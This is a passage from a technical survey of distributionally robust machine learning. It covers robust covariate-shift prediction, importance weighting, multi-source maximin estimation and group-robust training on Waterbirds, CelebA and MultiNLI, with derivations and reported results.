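A covariate-only set keeps P(y | x) fixed and lets the adversary choose the inputs. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) instead assume that the developer knows which inputs the model will meet, and let the adversary choose the labels. Sample selection bias arises when some kinds of example are more likely than others to enter the training data, as when older people answer a survey more often. If selection depends only on x, the result is covariate shift. The method suits a developer who has plenty of unlabelled data from where the model will be used. For example, hospital B could send hospital A thousands of arrival records long before anyone has compiled the outcomes.

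### Labels that must match the training averages

Let P(x) be the training density and Q(x) the known target density, and let f(x, y) be a list of features, such as the label itself and the label multiplied by age. Their averages over the training data are c. The uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal U = \Big\{Q(x)\,g(y\mid x)\;:\;\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,f(x,y)=c\Big\}$$

The adversary may pick any label probabilities g that reproduce these averages on hospital A's patients. With the two features above, g must match A's overall admission rate and the mean age of its admitted patients.

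Liu and Ziebart assume covariate shift, so the true P(y | x) meets the constraint and lies in the set. They use an adversary because the developer doesn't know P(y | x), not because they believe it differs between hospitals. The set also contains conditional shifts that leave the averages unchanged. Duchi and colleagues instead limit the effect of a hidden variable on the labels with a single number, δ.

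The learner's forecast h minimises the worst-case log loss on the target inputs:

$$\min_h\max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,\big[-\log h(y\mid x)\big]$$

If the learner knew g, the best forecast would be g itself, and its loss would be the entropy of the labels. The loss is linear in g and convex in h, so the two players can swap turns without changing the value of the game. The solution is therefore the g with the highest entropy on the target inputs among those that match the averages. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

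$$-Q(x)\big(\log g(y\mid x)+1\big)+P(x)\,\theta\cdot f(x,y)+\lambda(x)=0$$

where θ holds the multipliers for the averages and λ(x) makes the probabilities at x sum to one. Dividing by Q(x) and solving for g yields the predictor:

$$h(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\theta\cdot f(x,y)\Big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\theta\cdot f(x,y')\Big)}$$

This is logistic regression with the exponent multiplied by P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of training to target density. Confidence at x helps match the training averages in proportion to P(x) but reduces the entropy being maximized in proportion to Q(x), so the solution is confident where training data are plentiful relative to target data. Fitting θ requires no target labels, because the gradient is the observed averages minus the averages the model predicts on the training inputs.

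The method also guarantees that, if the averages and densities are accurate, the loss on the target is at most the entropy of the model's forecasts there. With two labels, that entropy is at most 1 bit, the loss from giving each label a probability of one half.

### How confidence falls with the density ratio

Suppose that, before scaling, a patient record's exponent is 3 higher for admission than for no admission. The table shows the robust forecast at three density ratios, with its log loss in bits in two cases. In the first, the training pattern holds and 95% of such patients need admission. In the second, the pattern is reversed and only 5% do.

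| P(x)/Q(x) | Forecast for admission | Loss if the pattern holds | Loss if it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.29 | 4.18 |
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 0.98 | 1.02 |

A logistic model without the ratio would predict a probability of 95.3% in every row. Where training data are scarce, the robust predictor gives up most of the possible gain to avoid the 4.18-bit loss. Because the ratio is positive, the scaling alone never changes which label is more probable. It therefore matters only to users who need the probability itself.

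The ratio can also exceed 1. At a ratio of 3, the same record gets a forecast of 99.99%, although nothing in hospital A's data supports so much confidence. Such errors have little effect on average because few of B's patients have such records, but they could matter a great deal to those few.

### Importance weighting and its variance

The usual remedy for sample selection bias is importance weighting, the method Shimodaira analysed, which multiplies each training loss by Q(x)/P(x). The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss at B if every kind of patient seen at B also occurs at A. Patients who are rare at A but common at B get very large weights. If people over ninety make up 0.1% of A's patients and 10% of B's, each of them gets a weight of 100, and a sample of 1,000 training records contains one of them on average. There is a 37% chance that it contains none, which leaves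 the model with no training data on a tenth of B's patients. If it contains exactly one, the estimated loss for that tenth depends entirely on one person's outcome.

Liu and Ziebart note that importance weighting has proven guarantees only when the average weight under the target distribution is finite. That average can easily be infinite, as it is when both distributions are normal with the same mean and the target variance is at least twice the training variance. Even when the weights are bounded, the error bound quoted in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight rises from 1 to 100, the developer needs 10,000 times as much data for the same bound.

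*Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) adds that the density ratio is hard to estimate. The robust predictor shares this weakness because it uses the inverse of that ratio. The paper's alternative requires only partial knowledge of the target, for instance that the average age lies between 40 and 45. It finds the distribution that fits this knowledge and is closest to the training data, then trains against a ball of distributions around it.

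Importance weighting is a special case of the robust method. If the developer assumes that the weighted training averages hold on the target inputs, Q(x) replaces P(x) in the constraint. The ratio in the exponent becomes Q(x)/Q(x) = 1, and the solution is importance-weighted logistic regression. The two methods therefore differ in how far the training averages are assumed to generalise.

### Results on four datasets

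Liu and Ziebart tested the method on four UCI datasets with two labels each, drawing biased training samples and unbiased test samples 50 times per dataset. The paper shows the results as a chart, but the reviews and author reply published by NIPS, the conference where it appeared, include average log losses. Giving each label a probability of one half yields a log loss of 1.

| Dataset | Task | Logistic regression | Importance weighting | Robust |
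|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | edible or poisonous | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.95 |
| Car | acceptable or not | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Tic-tac-toe | whether X wins | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Nursery | whether to recommend | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The robust method beat a coin flip on all four datasets, while the other two methods did so only on Nursery. A log loss of 0.95 is equivalent to always giving the correct label a probability of 52%. The robust method's equivalent probability was 58% on Car and 51% on Tic-tac-toe. On Nursery, where the training pattern extended to the target, it was 66%, compared with 76% for the other two methods.

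The very high losses in the Mushroom row partly reflect the experimental settings. Liu and Ziebart gave the other methods the best regularisation they found, but they note that strong enough regularisation pushes any of these models towards 50/50 predictions, so a wider search would have brought both losses down to about 1. The results do show that the robust method doesn't need this tuning, which a developer cannot do reliably without target labels.

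### What each method assumes where there are no data

Suppose again that hospital A has never seen a child, and that a tenth of hospital B's patients are children. Importance weighting cannot give children any weight, so the forecasts for them depend entirely on the form of the model. A logistic model extrapolates its linear trend from adults to children, and is often most confident farthest from the adult data. The robust method assumes that children's labels could be anything, because the constraint does not restrict them where P(x) = 0, so its forecast for children is exactly even odds.

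No data available before deployment can show which assumption is better. A's labelled records and B's unlabelled ones would look the same whether feverish children needed admission 90% of the time or 10%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this argument formally for prediction sets, which list several possible labels for each input. Labelled training data and target inputs do not determine the target's label probabilities when P(y | x) may change without restriction. The covariate-shift assumption solves this problem only for inputs that occur in both places.

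*Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves a limit on how much it can help to fill in the gaps by assuming that similar patients have similar risks. When the training and target inputs overlap poorly, the best possible estimate of a target average improves slowly with more data, however smooth the true relationship is.

### Whether the predictor is too cautious

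A NIPS reviewer objected that the robust method was only marginally better than uniform guessing on most of the datasets. Liu and Ziebart replied that beating uniform guessing was hard on these tasks, and that real systems need predictors that "appropriately answer with 'I don't know'". The reply is convincing if someone can act on that answer, for example by sending a patient to a doctor or paying for a few labels, but weaker if the system has to make a decision anyway.

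Liu and Ziebart (2017) accept part of this objection in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, where they acknowledge that their original method can be too conservative when there are many inputs. Suppose a record has 20 independent inputs, each with a density ratio of 0.8. The ratio for the whole record is then 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, and the forecast in the earlier example falls from 95% to 51%. The ratio includes all 20 inputs, even though none has shifted much and some may have nothing to do with admission.

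Their remedy is to let the developer state which features generalise. In one test, they sorted documents into six categories. They trained the model on documents represented by their English and French text, then tested it on documents represented by their German and French text. The original robust method avoided the large log losses of logistic regression (11.04) and importance weighting (10.39), but its loss of 2.44 bits was barely better than the 2.58 bits from guessing evenly among the six categories. Assuming that some features generalise reduced the robust method's loss to 1.88 bits.

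More features also reduce the caution, because each new average restricts the adversary. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) shows this in a simulation with a straight decision boundary. Adding second- and third-order features lowered the target loss from 0.74 to 0.53 and the entropy of the forecasts from 0.93 to 0.73. The extra features helped, although they weren't needed to describe the boundary, because they prevented the adversary from matching the averages only where target data were rare.

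Segovia-Martín and colleagues combine the two approaches. They cap the training weights at a number C and reduce confidence only where the cap takes effect:

$$\text{training weight}=\min\!\Big(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},\,C\Big),\qquad \text{confidence factor}=\min\!\Big(C\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\,1\Big)$$

For a record that is 100 times as common at B as at A, importance weighting uses a weight of 100 and keeps full confidence, while the robust method uses a weight of 1 and lowers confidence by multiplying the exponent by 0.01. With C = 10, the combined method uses a weight of 10 and multiplies the exponent by 0.1. The combined method had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 of 21 comparisons on real data. Its largest gains were on newsgroup posts from different periods, where its error was between 11% and 22% and every other method's was at least 34%. Most of its other gains were a few points or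 less. The combined method also sets its regularisation differently, so the weights may not explain the whole gap on the newsgroups.

### Mixtures of label relationships from several sources

Data from several hospitals offer another way to limit the adversary. It has to build the target's P(y | x) from the relationships observed at those hospitals, instead of matching averages.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, developed this idea for linear regression. Each source has its own coefficient vector b, and the inputs have the same covariance matrix Σ everywhere. The learner picks one vector β to maximise the variance explained at the worst source:

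$$\max_\beta\min_{b}\ \big(2\beta^\top\Sigma b-\beta^\top\Sigma\beta\big)$$

The expression is linear in b, so the minimum does not change if the adversary may also use any mixture of the sources' vectors. For a fixed mixture b, the best β is b itself, which explains a variance of bᵀΣb. The solution is therefore the mixture closest to zero, with distance measured by Σ.

Their example has two independent inputs with variance 1. The first always has a coefficient of 1, and the second has a coefficient η that varies by source between −4 and 6. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives (1, 1), which explains a variance of 2η. This ranges from −8 to 12, and a negative value means that the predictions are worse than a constant. The robust solution, (1, 0), keeps the effect that all the sources share and drops the one that changes sign, so it explains a variance of exactly 1 at every source.

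If the regression coefficients for some mixture of the sources are all zero, the robust solution predicts a constant. This would happen if fever were the only input and the sources included one hospital where fever signals danger and another where it signals safety. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat such a result as a warning that ordinary regression on the pooled data may be misleading.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, extend the approach to classification with known target inputs. With L sources and mixture weights γ, the objective is

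$$\min_\theta\max_{\gamma}\ \sum_{l=1}^{L}\gamma_l\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P_l(y\mid x)}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

In an ordinary group set, increasing a hospital's weight gives more influence to both its patients and its labels. Here the patients are always B's, and only the relationship between symptoms and admission changes. The guarantee applies if B's relationship is a mixture of the sources' relationships, with the same weights for every patient. It can fail if B resembles one source for children and another for adults. Each source's relationship also has to be estimated at B's inputs, so if a source has no data on children, its estimates for them are extrapolations.

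*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, addresses the case where even the target inputs are scarce. The adversary may change the mixture weights β within a radius ε₂ of equal weights, and may also move each target input by up to ε₁. For m unlabelled target inputs, training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk:

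$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\beta}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ \max_{\|z'-z_i\|\le\varepsilon_1}\ \ell\Big(\theta;\,z',\ \sum_k\beta_k\,\hat p_k(\cdot\mid x_i)\Big)$$

Here zᵢ is a neural network's internal representation of xᵢ, and p̂ₖ is the label forecast of a model fitted to source k. In one test, models trained on photographs of house numbers had to classify handwritten digits, with only ten unlabelled examples of each digit. Ordinary training was 59.6% accurate, and the best earlier adaptation method reached 66.8%. The new method reached 91.3% using label forecasts from models fitted with that earlier method, and 87.0% using forecasts from ordinarily trained models.

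The experimenters used ten labelled target images per digit to choose ε₁ and ε₂ and to tune the competing methods, which a developer with no target labels could not do. The ten "sources" were random subsamples of a single dataset, so the relationship between inputs and labels probably differed little among them, and much of the gain may come from moving the inputs.

In a second test, the target lay far outside the set. The test used a version of the handwritten digits where colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the target. Accuracy rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%, because reweighting forecasts that all rely on colour cannot produce one that ignores it. A group-based robust method that trained on labelled target data reached 73.1%.

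## Mixtures of known groups: birds, faces and sentence pairs

A model can learn to ignore a misleading cue, such as the colour in the last test of the previous section, if the training data include some examples where the cue misleads and the developer knows which ones they are. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used a group set for this purpose. Each group combines one label with one value of a misleading attribute, and training minimises the mean loss of the worst group. Unlike the latent-category sets of Hu and colleagues, this set has no radius, so the adversary can put all its weight on one group, however small.

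### Labels crossed with misleading attributes

They used three datasets:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, which the researchers made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The smallest of the four groups is the 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA is the collection of faces described earlier, with hair colour as the label. The misleading attribute is gender, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.
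- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so negation became a clue. Three labels, with and without negation, make six groups, and the smallest is the 1,521 pairs where the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

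Training requires the group of every example, but the finished model receives only the input.

### What changing the group shares does to the labels

The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds. This implies about 1,064 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 3,491 landbirds on land. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the group counts for the other two datasets. The table shows how well each attribute predicts the label in training, and how well it does so when every group has the same weight.

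| Probability | In training | With equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, given a water background | 85% | 50% |
| Waterbird, given a land background | 1.6% | 50% |
| Blond, given a man | 2% | 50% |
| Blond, given a woman | 24% | 50% |
| Contradiction, given a negation | 76% | 33% |
| Contradiction, given no negation | 30% | 33% |

The adversary can also put all the weight on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. A model that relies on the background then gets every image wrong.

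The set therefore changes P(y | background), which is the correlation that the developer wants to break. Whether it also changes P(y | x) depends on how much the whole input reveals. Write a(x) for the attribute, which is part of the input, and w(a, y) for the ratio of a group's share under Q to its share in training. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q(y'\mid x)}=\frac{w(a(x),y)}{w(a(x),y')}\cdot\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y'\mid x)}$$

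If a photograph shows clearly which bird it contains, one of the two labels has probability zero whatever the group weights. If every photograph is this clear, the set allows only covariate shift. Suppose instead that a bird over water is blurred, and its outline is four times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. In the training distribution, the background is stronger evidence than the outline, and the bird is a waterbird with probability 59%. If the groups have equal weight, that probability falls to 20%, so relying on the background, which was right for this photograph in training, becomes a mistake.

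The labels in Waterbirds come from each bird's species, so they should be close to certain. Sentence pairs are more ambiguous, even though the researchers removed those on which annotators reached no consensus. Groups that differ in ambiguity also differ in the lowest loss any model can reach, and the raw-loss objective does not adjust for that difference.

If the input does determine the label, a rich enough model with enough data gains nothing from robust training, as with any covariate-only set. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, the features that suffice for the training distribution also suffice for an ideal distribution without misleading correlations, provided both contain the same inputs. Real training sets don't meet that condition. The 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land can't cover every way such a bird might look, so any benefit of group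 robust training here has to come from making better use of limited data.

### Moving weight toward the worst group

The training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example (x, y) from it and computes the loss ℓ. It multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step in proportion to the new weight:

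$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell},\qquad q\leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2 and 0.1, and η_q is 0.01. After 100 draws from each group, the group with the higher loss has 6.7 times the weight of the other, or 87% of the total. An earlier algorithm trained at each step on the group with the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version, which changes the weights gradually, takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. For convex losses, they prove that the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

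Finding fixed weights that lead to the robust model requires solving the robust problem first. Such weights exist if the loss is convex, but may not if it is non-convex. In one counterexample with two training points, a compromise model has a loss of at most 0.6 on either point. But under any fixed weighting, the model with the lowest weighted average loss fits one point well and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

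### Networks that already fit every group

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with each method, using ResNet50 for the images and BERT for the sentences. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy for ordinary training, then robust training.

| Setting | Dataset | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
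| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
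| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

With standard settings, both methods classified almost every training example correctly, including those in the worst group. The largest group loss was therefore close to zero, so the robust objective had almost nothing left to reduce. The paper concludes that robust training did not improve results in this setting. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 17 points.

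The researchers then prevented the networks from fitting every training example. One way was to penalise large parameters by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss. They raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Under this penalty the network can't fit every example, and ordinary training does worst on the smallest group, even on the training data. Robust training still fits that group, and because the network can no longer memorise individual images, most of the accuracy carries over to new ones. Stopping the image networks after one pass through the data had a similar effect. On MultiNLI, larger penalties didn't help, but stopping after three passes instead of twenty did.

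Strong regularisation made ordinary training much worse on the smallest image groups, so comparing the two methods under it exaggerates the advantage of robust training. A fairer test uses each method's own best settings. This test also includes a simple alternative that samples equally often from every group.

| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: equal sampling | Worst group: robust | Average: ordinary | Average: robust |
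|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

The objective can be met on all three datasets, but average accuracy falls by one to four points. On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieves most of the gain, so the group labels and the regularisation matter more than the adversary. The adversary makes a large difference only on MultiNLI, where equal sampling seems to give the rarest group too much weight and so harm the others.

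The best robust results on the images also depend on a correction for group size. Even with a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples before the adversary compares the groups. At C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the correction was too large, and the small groups did better than the large ones.

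The researchers chose all these settings, including when to stop training, for the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. For Waterbirds, they built a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

### Why the weights lose their effect

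The result of Zhai and colleagues about models that fit all their training data explains why regularisation matters so much. A small linear model shows how it works. Suppose it learns from ten bird images, nine with the usual background and one with the unusual background. Each image has three non-zero inputs:

- a shape input of ±1, which always agrees with the label;
- a background input of ±3, which agrees with the label in the nine usual images;
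- an input of size 3 that belongs to that image alone, and stands for the details that a large network can memorise.

The model has twelve parameters, all starting at zero, and trains on squared loss with labels of ±1. The table gives its score on new images multiplied by the correct label, so a positive number means a correct answer.

| Training | New image, usual background | New image, unusual background |
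|---|---|---|
| No penalty, any positive weights | +0.81 | −0.18 |
| λ = 10, equal weight for each image | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| λ = 10, equal weight for each group | +0.14 | +0.01 |

Without a penalty, the model fits all ten images exactly. It relies mostly on the background and gets the unusual image right by memorising its details, which don't help with the next unusual image. Extra weight makes the model memorise that image sooner but doesn't change the final parameters.

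The algebra shows how a penalty changes this. Let qᵢ be the weight of image i, and let s and b be the parameters for shape and background. Solving for the ten memorising parameters leaves a problem in s and b only:

$$\min_{s,b}\ \ s^2+b^2+\sum_i\frac{r_i^2}{9+\lambda/q_i}$$

Here rᵢ is 1 − s − 3b for a usual image and 1 − s + 3b for the unusual one. As λ goes to zero, the weights qᵢ drop out of the formula. They matter only when λ/qᵢ is large compared with 9. At λ = 1, equal group weights still leave the unusual background at −0.11. The pattern at λ = 10 matches the experiments, where a strong penalty made ordinary training do worse on the smallest groups and robust training do better.

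Zhai and colleagues extend the linear argument to very wide networks. The parameters of such a network move so little during training that its output is almost a linear function of them. The gradient of the output at the starting point replaces the inputs in the argument, and again training can reach only one solution that fits all the labels. As the width grows, the gap between the final predictions of the reweighted and ordinary networks shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. The proof assumes squared loss and example weights that converge to positive values. For classification, they cite an earlier proof that a linear classifier converges to the same maximum-margin boundary with or without fixed example weights, if the learning rate is small enough.

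These theorems describe the end of a very long training run. Real networks have finite width and stop after a finite number of steps, so the weights can still have some effect. This may be why robust training helped on Waterbirds even with standard settings.

### Groups that mix the wrong examples

The method also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Zhou and colleagues give an example with a misleading attribute S and a label Y, both 0 or 1. In one group, Y is always 1 when S = 1 and evenly split when S = 0. In the other, Y is always 0 when S = 0 and evenly split when S = 1. Suppose S itself is evenly split in both groups. If the first group has weight q, then

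$$P(Y=1\mid S=1)=\frac{1+q}{2},\qquad P(Y=1\mid S=0)=\frac{q}{2}$$

The difference is one half for every q. No mixture of these groups removes the correlation, so the uncertainty set does not contain the distribution the developer cares about.

They built the same conflict into CelebA by dividing the faces into two groups. One group contained all 1,387 blond men and 48,749 dark-haired women. Any extra weight for the blond men therefore also went to 35 times as many dark-haired women, which strengthened the link between women and dark hair. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, always measured on the correct groups.

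| Task | Ordinary | Group robust, correct groups | Group robust, mixed groups | Group-conditional, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Toxic tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With mixed groups, robust training was about as accurate on the worst group as ordinary training. The researchers designed the mixed groups for CelebA and MultiNLI to cause this failure. The tweets are a more natural case, because the mixed groups were the writers' dialects and the correct groups were combinations of dialect and label. Groups found by a clustering algorithm were no better, with 32.8% accuracy on the worst group.

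The last column shows their remedy, group-conditional robust training, in which the adversary may also reweight examples inside each group. On CelebA it could raise an example to ten times its usual weight within its group. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but compared with ordinary training, average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.3% on CelebA and from 79.7% to 72.0% on the tweets. The adversary picks individual examples by their loss, so mislabeled examples can gain weight, as in the broad subpopulation sets. The researchers also chose their models using validation data labeled with the correct groups, which a developer with only mixed groups would not have.

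Extra groups do less harm. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with the related attribute of wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the original four groups, was 78.9% when training with the 64 groups, 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. A developer who is unsure which attribute misleads the model should therefore probably split the data too finely rather than too coarsely, as long as the groups don't become too small to learn from.

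### Using the labels alone as groups

A developer who doesn't know the attributes can still use the labels as groups, which gives a set of label shifts. This would not help on Waterbirds, because changing only the shares of the two kinds of bird leaves 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds over water. If the two kinds become equally common, the probability of a waterbird given a water background rises from 85% to 95%, so the background becomes a stronger clue.

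Label-share sets suit a different problem, in which some classes are harder than others and may become more common. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem on ImageNet, where an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has an average error of about 24% but an error of about 80% on some classes. They let the adversary choose any label distribution within a given KL radius of the training distribution.

To test the trained models, they found the label distribution within a given KL distance on which the models performed worst. Robust training reduced the error on that distribution by about 8 points for the training images, but by only about 2.5 points for new ones. The best radius was 0.1. Larger radii made training unstable and widened the gap between training and validation error. Fixing the weights at a worst-case distribution from the start didn't reduce the error on the hard classes the way robust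 training did, and it made the error on the easy classes significantly worse. This is probably because the network had to fit the most difficult images before it had learned anything from the easy ones.

### Groups that change internally

A group set assumes that the examples within each group stay the same, so that the waterbirds on land seen in use resemble the 56 in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the groups themselves change. Their adversary chooses the group shares freely and may also move each example in group g by up to ε_g, without changing its label:

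$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_g\beta_gQ_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\Big\},\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

W∞ is the largest distance that any example has to move, measured in the network's last internal representation of the image. Small groups get a larger radius because a few examples represent a group poorly. The 56 waterbirds on land may move almost eight times as far as the landbirds on land. During training, the algorithm shifts each representation one step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has gone beyond ε_g, and then updates the group weights and the model as before.

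The researchers made test sets in which the smallest group differed from its training examples. In CelebA, the training images showed blond men without glasses and the test images showed blond men with glasses. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were ducks and other waterfowl in training, and seabirds in the test. In a third dataset, of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

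| Dataset | Group set, original test | Hierarchical set, original test | Group set, changed group | Hierarchical set, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

On CelebA, glasses lowered the group set's score by almost 30 points and the hierarchical set's by 18, so glasses are a larger change than the hierarchical set's radius covers.

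In the Waterbirds row, accuracy was higher after the change because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, the group set scored 94.1% on the original test and the hierarchical set 95.1%, so both did better without the change, as expected. The error also means that earlier papers counted some correct answers as failures on the worst group.

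### How the method compares now

Group robust training remains close to the best available method on the standard tests. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, no method beat its worst-group accuracy by more than two points on any of the three original datasets. SSA, which infers most of the group labels from a small labelled validation set, scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, about as good as training with every group label.

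Results are less favourable when data are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods on nine image tasks. Most tasks had 800 training images, with only eight in each minority group and two more for validation. Group robust training with correct group labels raised the accuracy averaged over the four groups on all nine tasks, by 0.3 to 17 points. In one pair of tasks, a model had to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour, and the colour predicted the diagnosis. On one version of the slides, group robust training also had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method, 75.6%, compared with 42.1% before correction. On hair colour in CelebA, though, worst-group accuracy rose by only one or two points.

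The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which had higher average group accuracy than group robust training on eight of the nine tasks. It uses an image generator to alter each training picture until the model changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer also changed. If only the background or another irrelevant feature changed, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label, which gives more examples to the groups that had almost none. The method needs no group labels, but in this study the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so the method used information that its competitors lacked.

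The design also put group robust training at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already finished ordinary training. On seven of the nine tasks, those networks classified every training image correctly. The adversary therefore started with almost no loss to act on, and any improvement depended on the strong parameter penalty they added.

They repeated the tests with group labels inferred by clustering images according to which parts of each image influenced the network's prediction. This worked well when the misleading feature was the brightness of a plain background, but it found no usable groups for gender in CelebA. In a task about smiling faces with a misleading watermark, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. Yet worst-group accuracy on that task was 40.8% with the inferred labels and 4.8% with the correct ones. Bad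 labels are unlikely to be better than good ones, and the researchers attribute such reversals to unreliable model selection. With two validation images in a minority group, one image changes the group's measured accuracy by 50 points.

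## Mixtures of topics in language modelling, and measuring loss against what is achievable

Group robust training compares groups by their raw loss, which is misleading when some groups are inherently harder to predict than others. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* when working with language models, which assign a probability to each next word given the preceding words.

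They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the mean log loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When the researchers added 4.5 million sentences of news, so that reviews made up 10% of the data, perplexity on new reviews rose to 43, even though the training data still included all the original review sentences.

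### The next word as a label

In language modelling, the input x is the sentence so far and the label y is the next word. Changing the share of each topic generally changes P(y | x). Suppose "food" follows an opening "The" 2% of the time in reviews and 0.1% of the time in news, and both kinds of sentence open with "The" equally often. If reviews make up 10% of the data, the chance of "food" after "The" is 0.29%, but it is 2% in a test on reviews alone. Later in the sentence, the earlier words usually reveal the topic, so the shares matter less.

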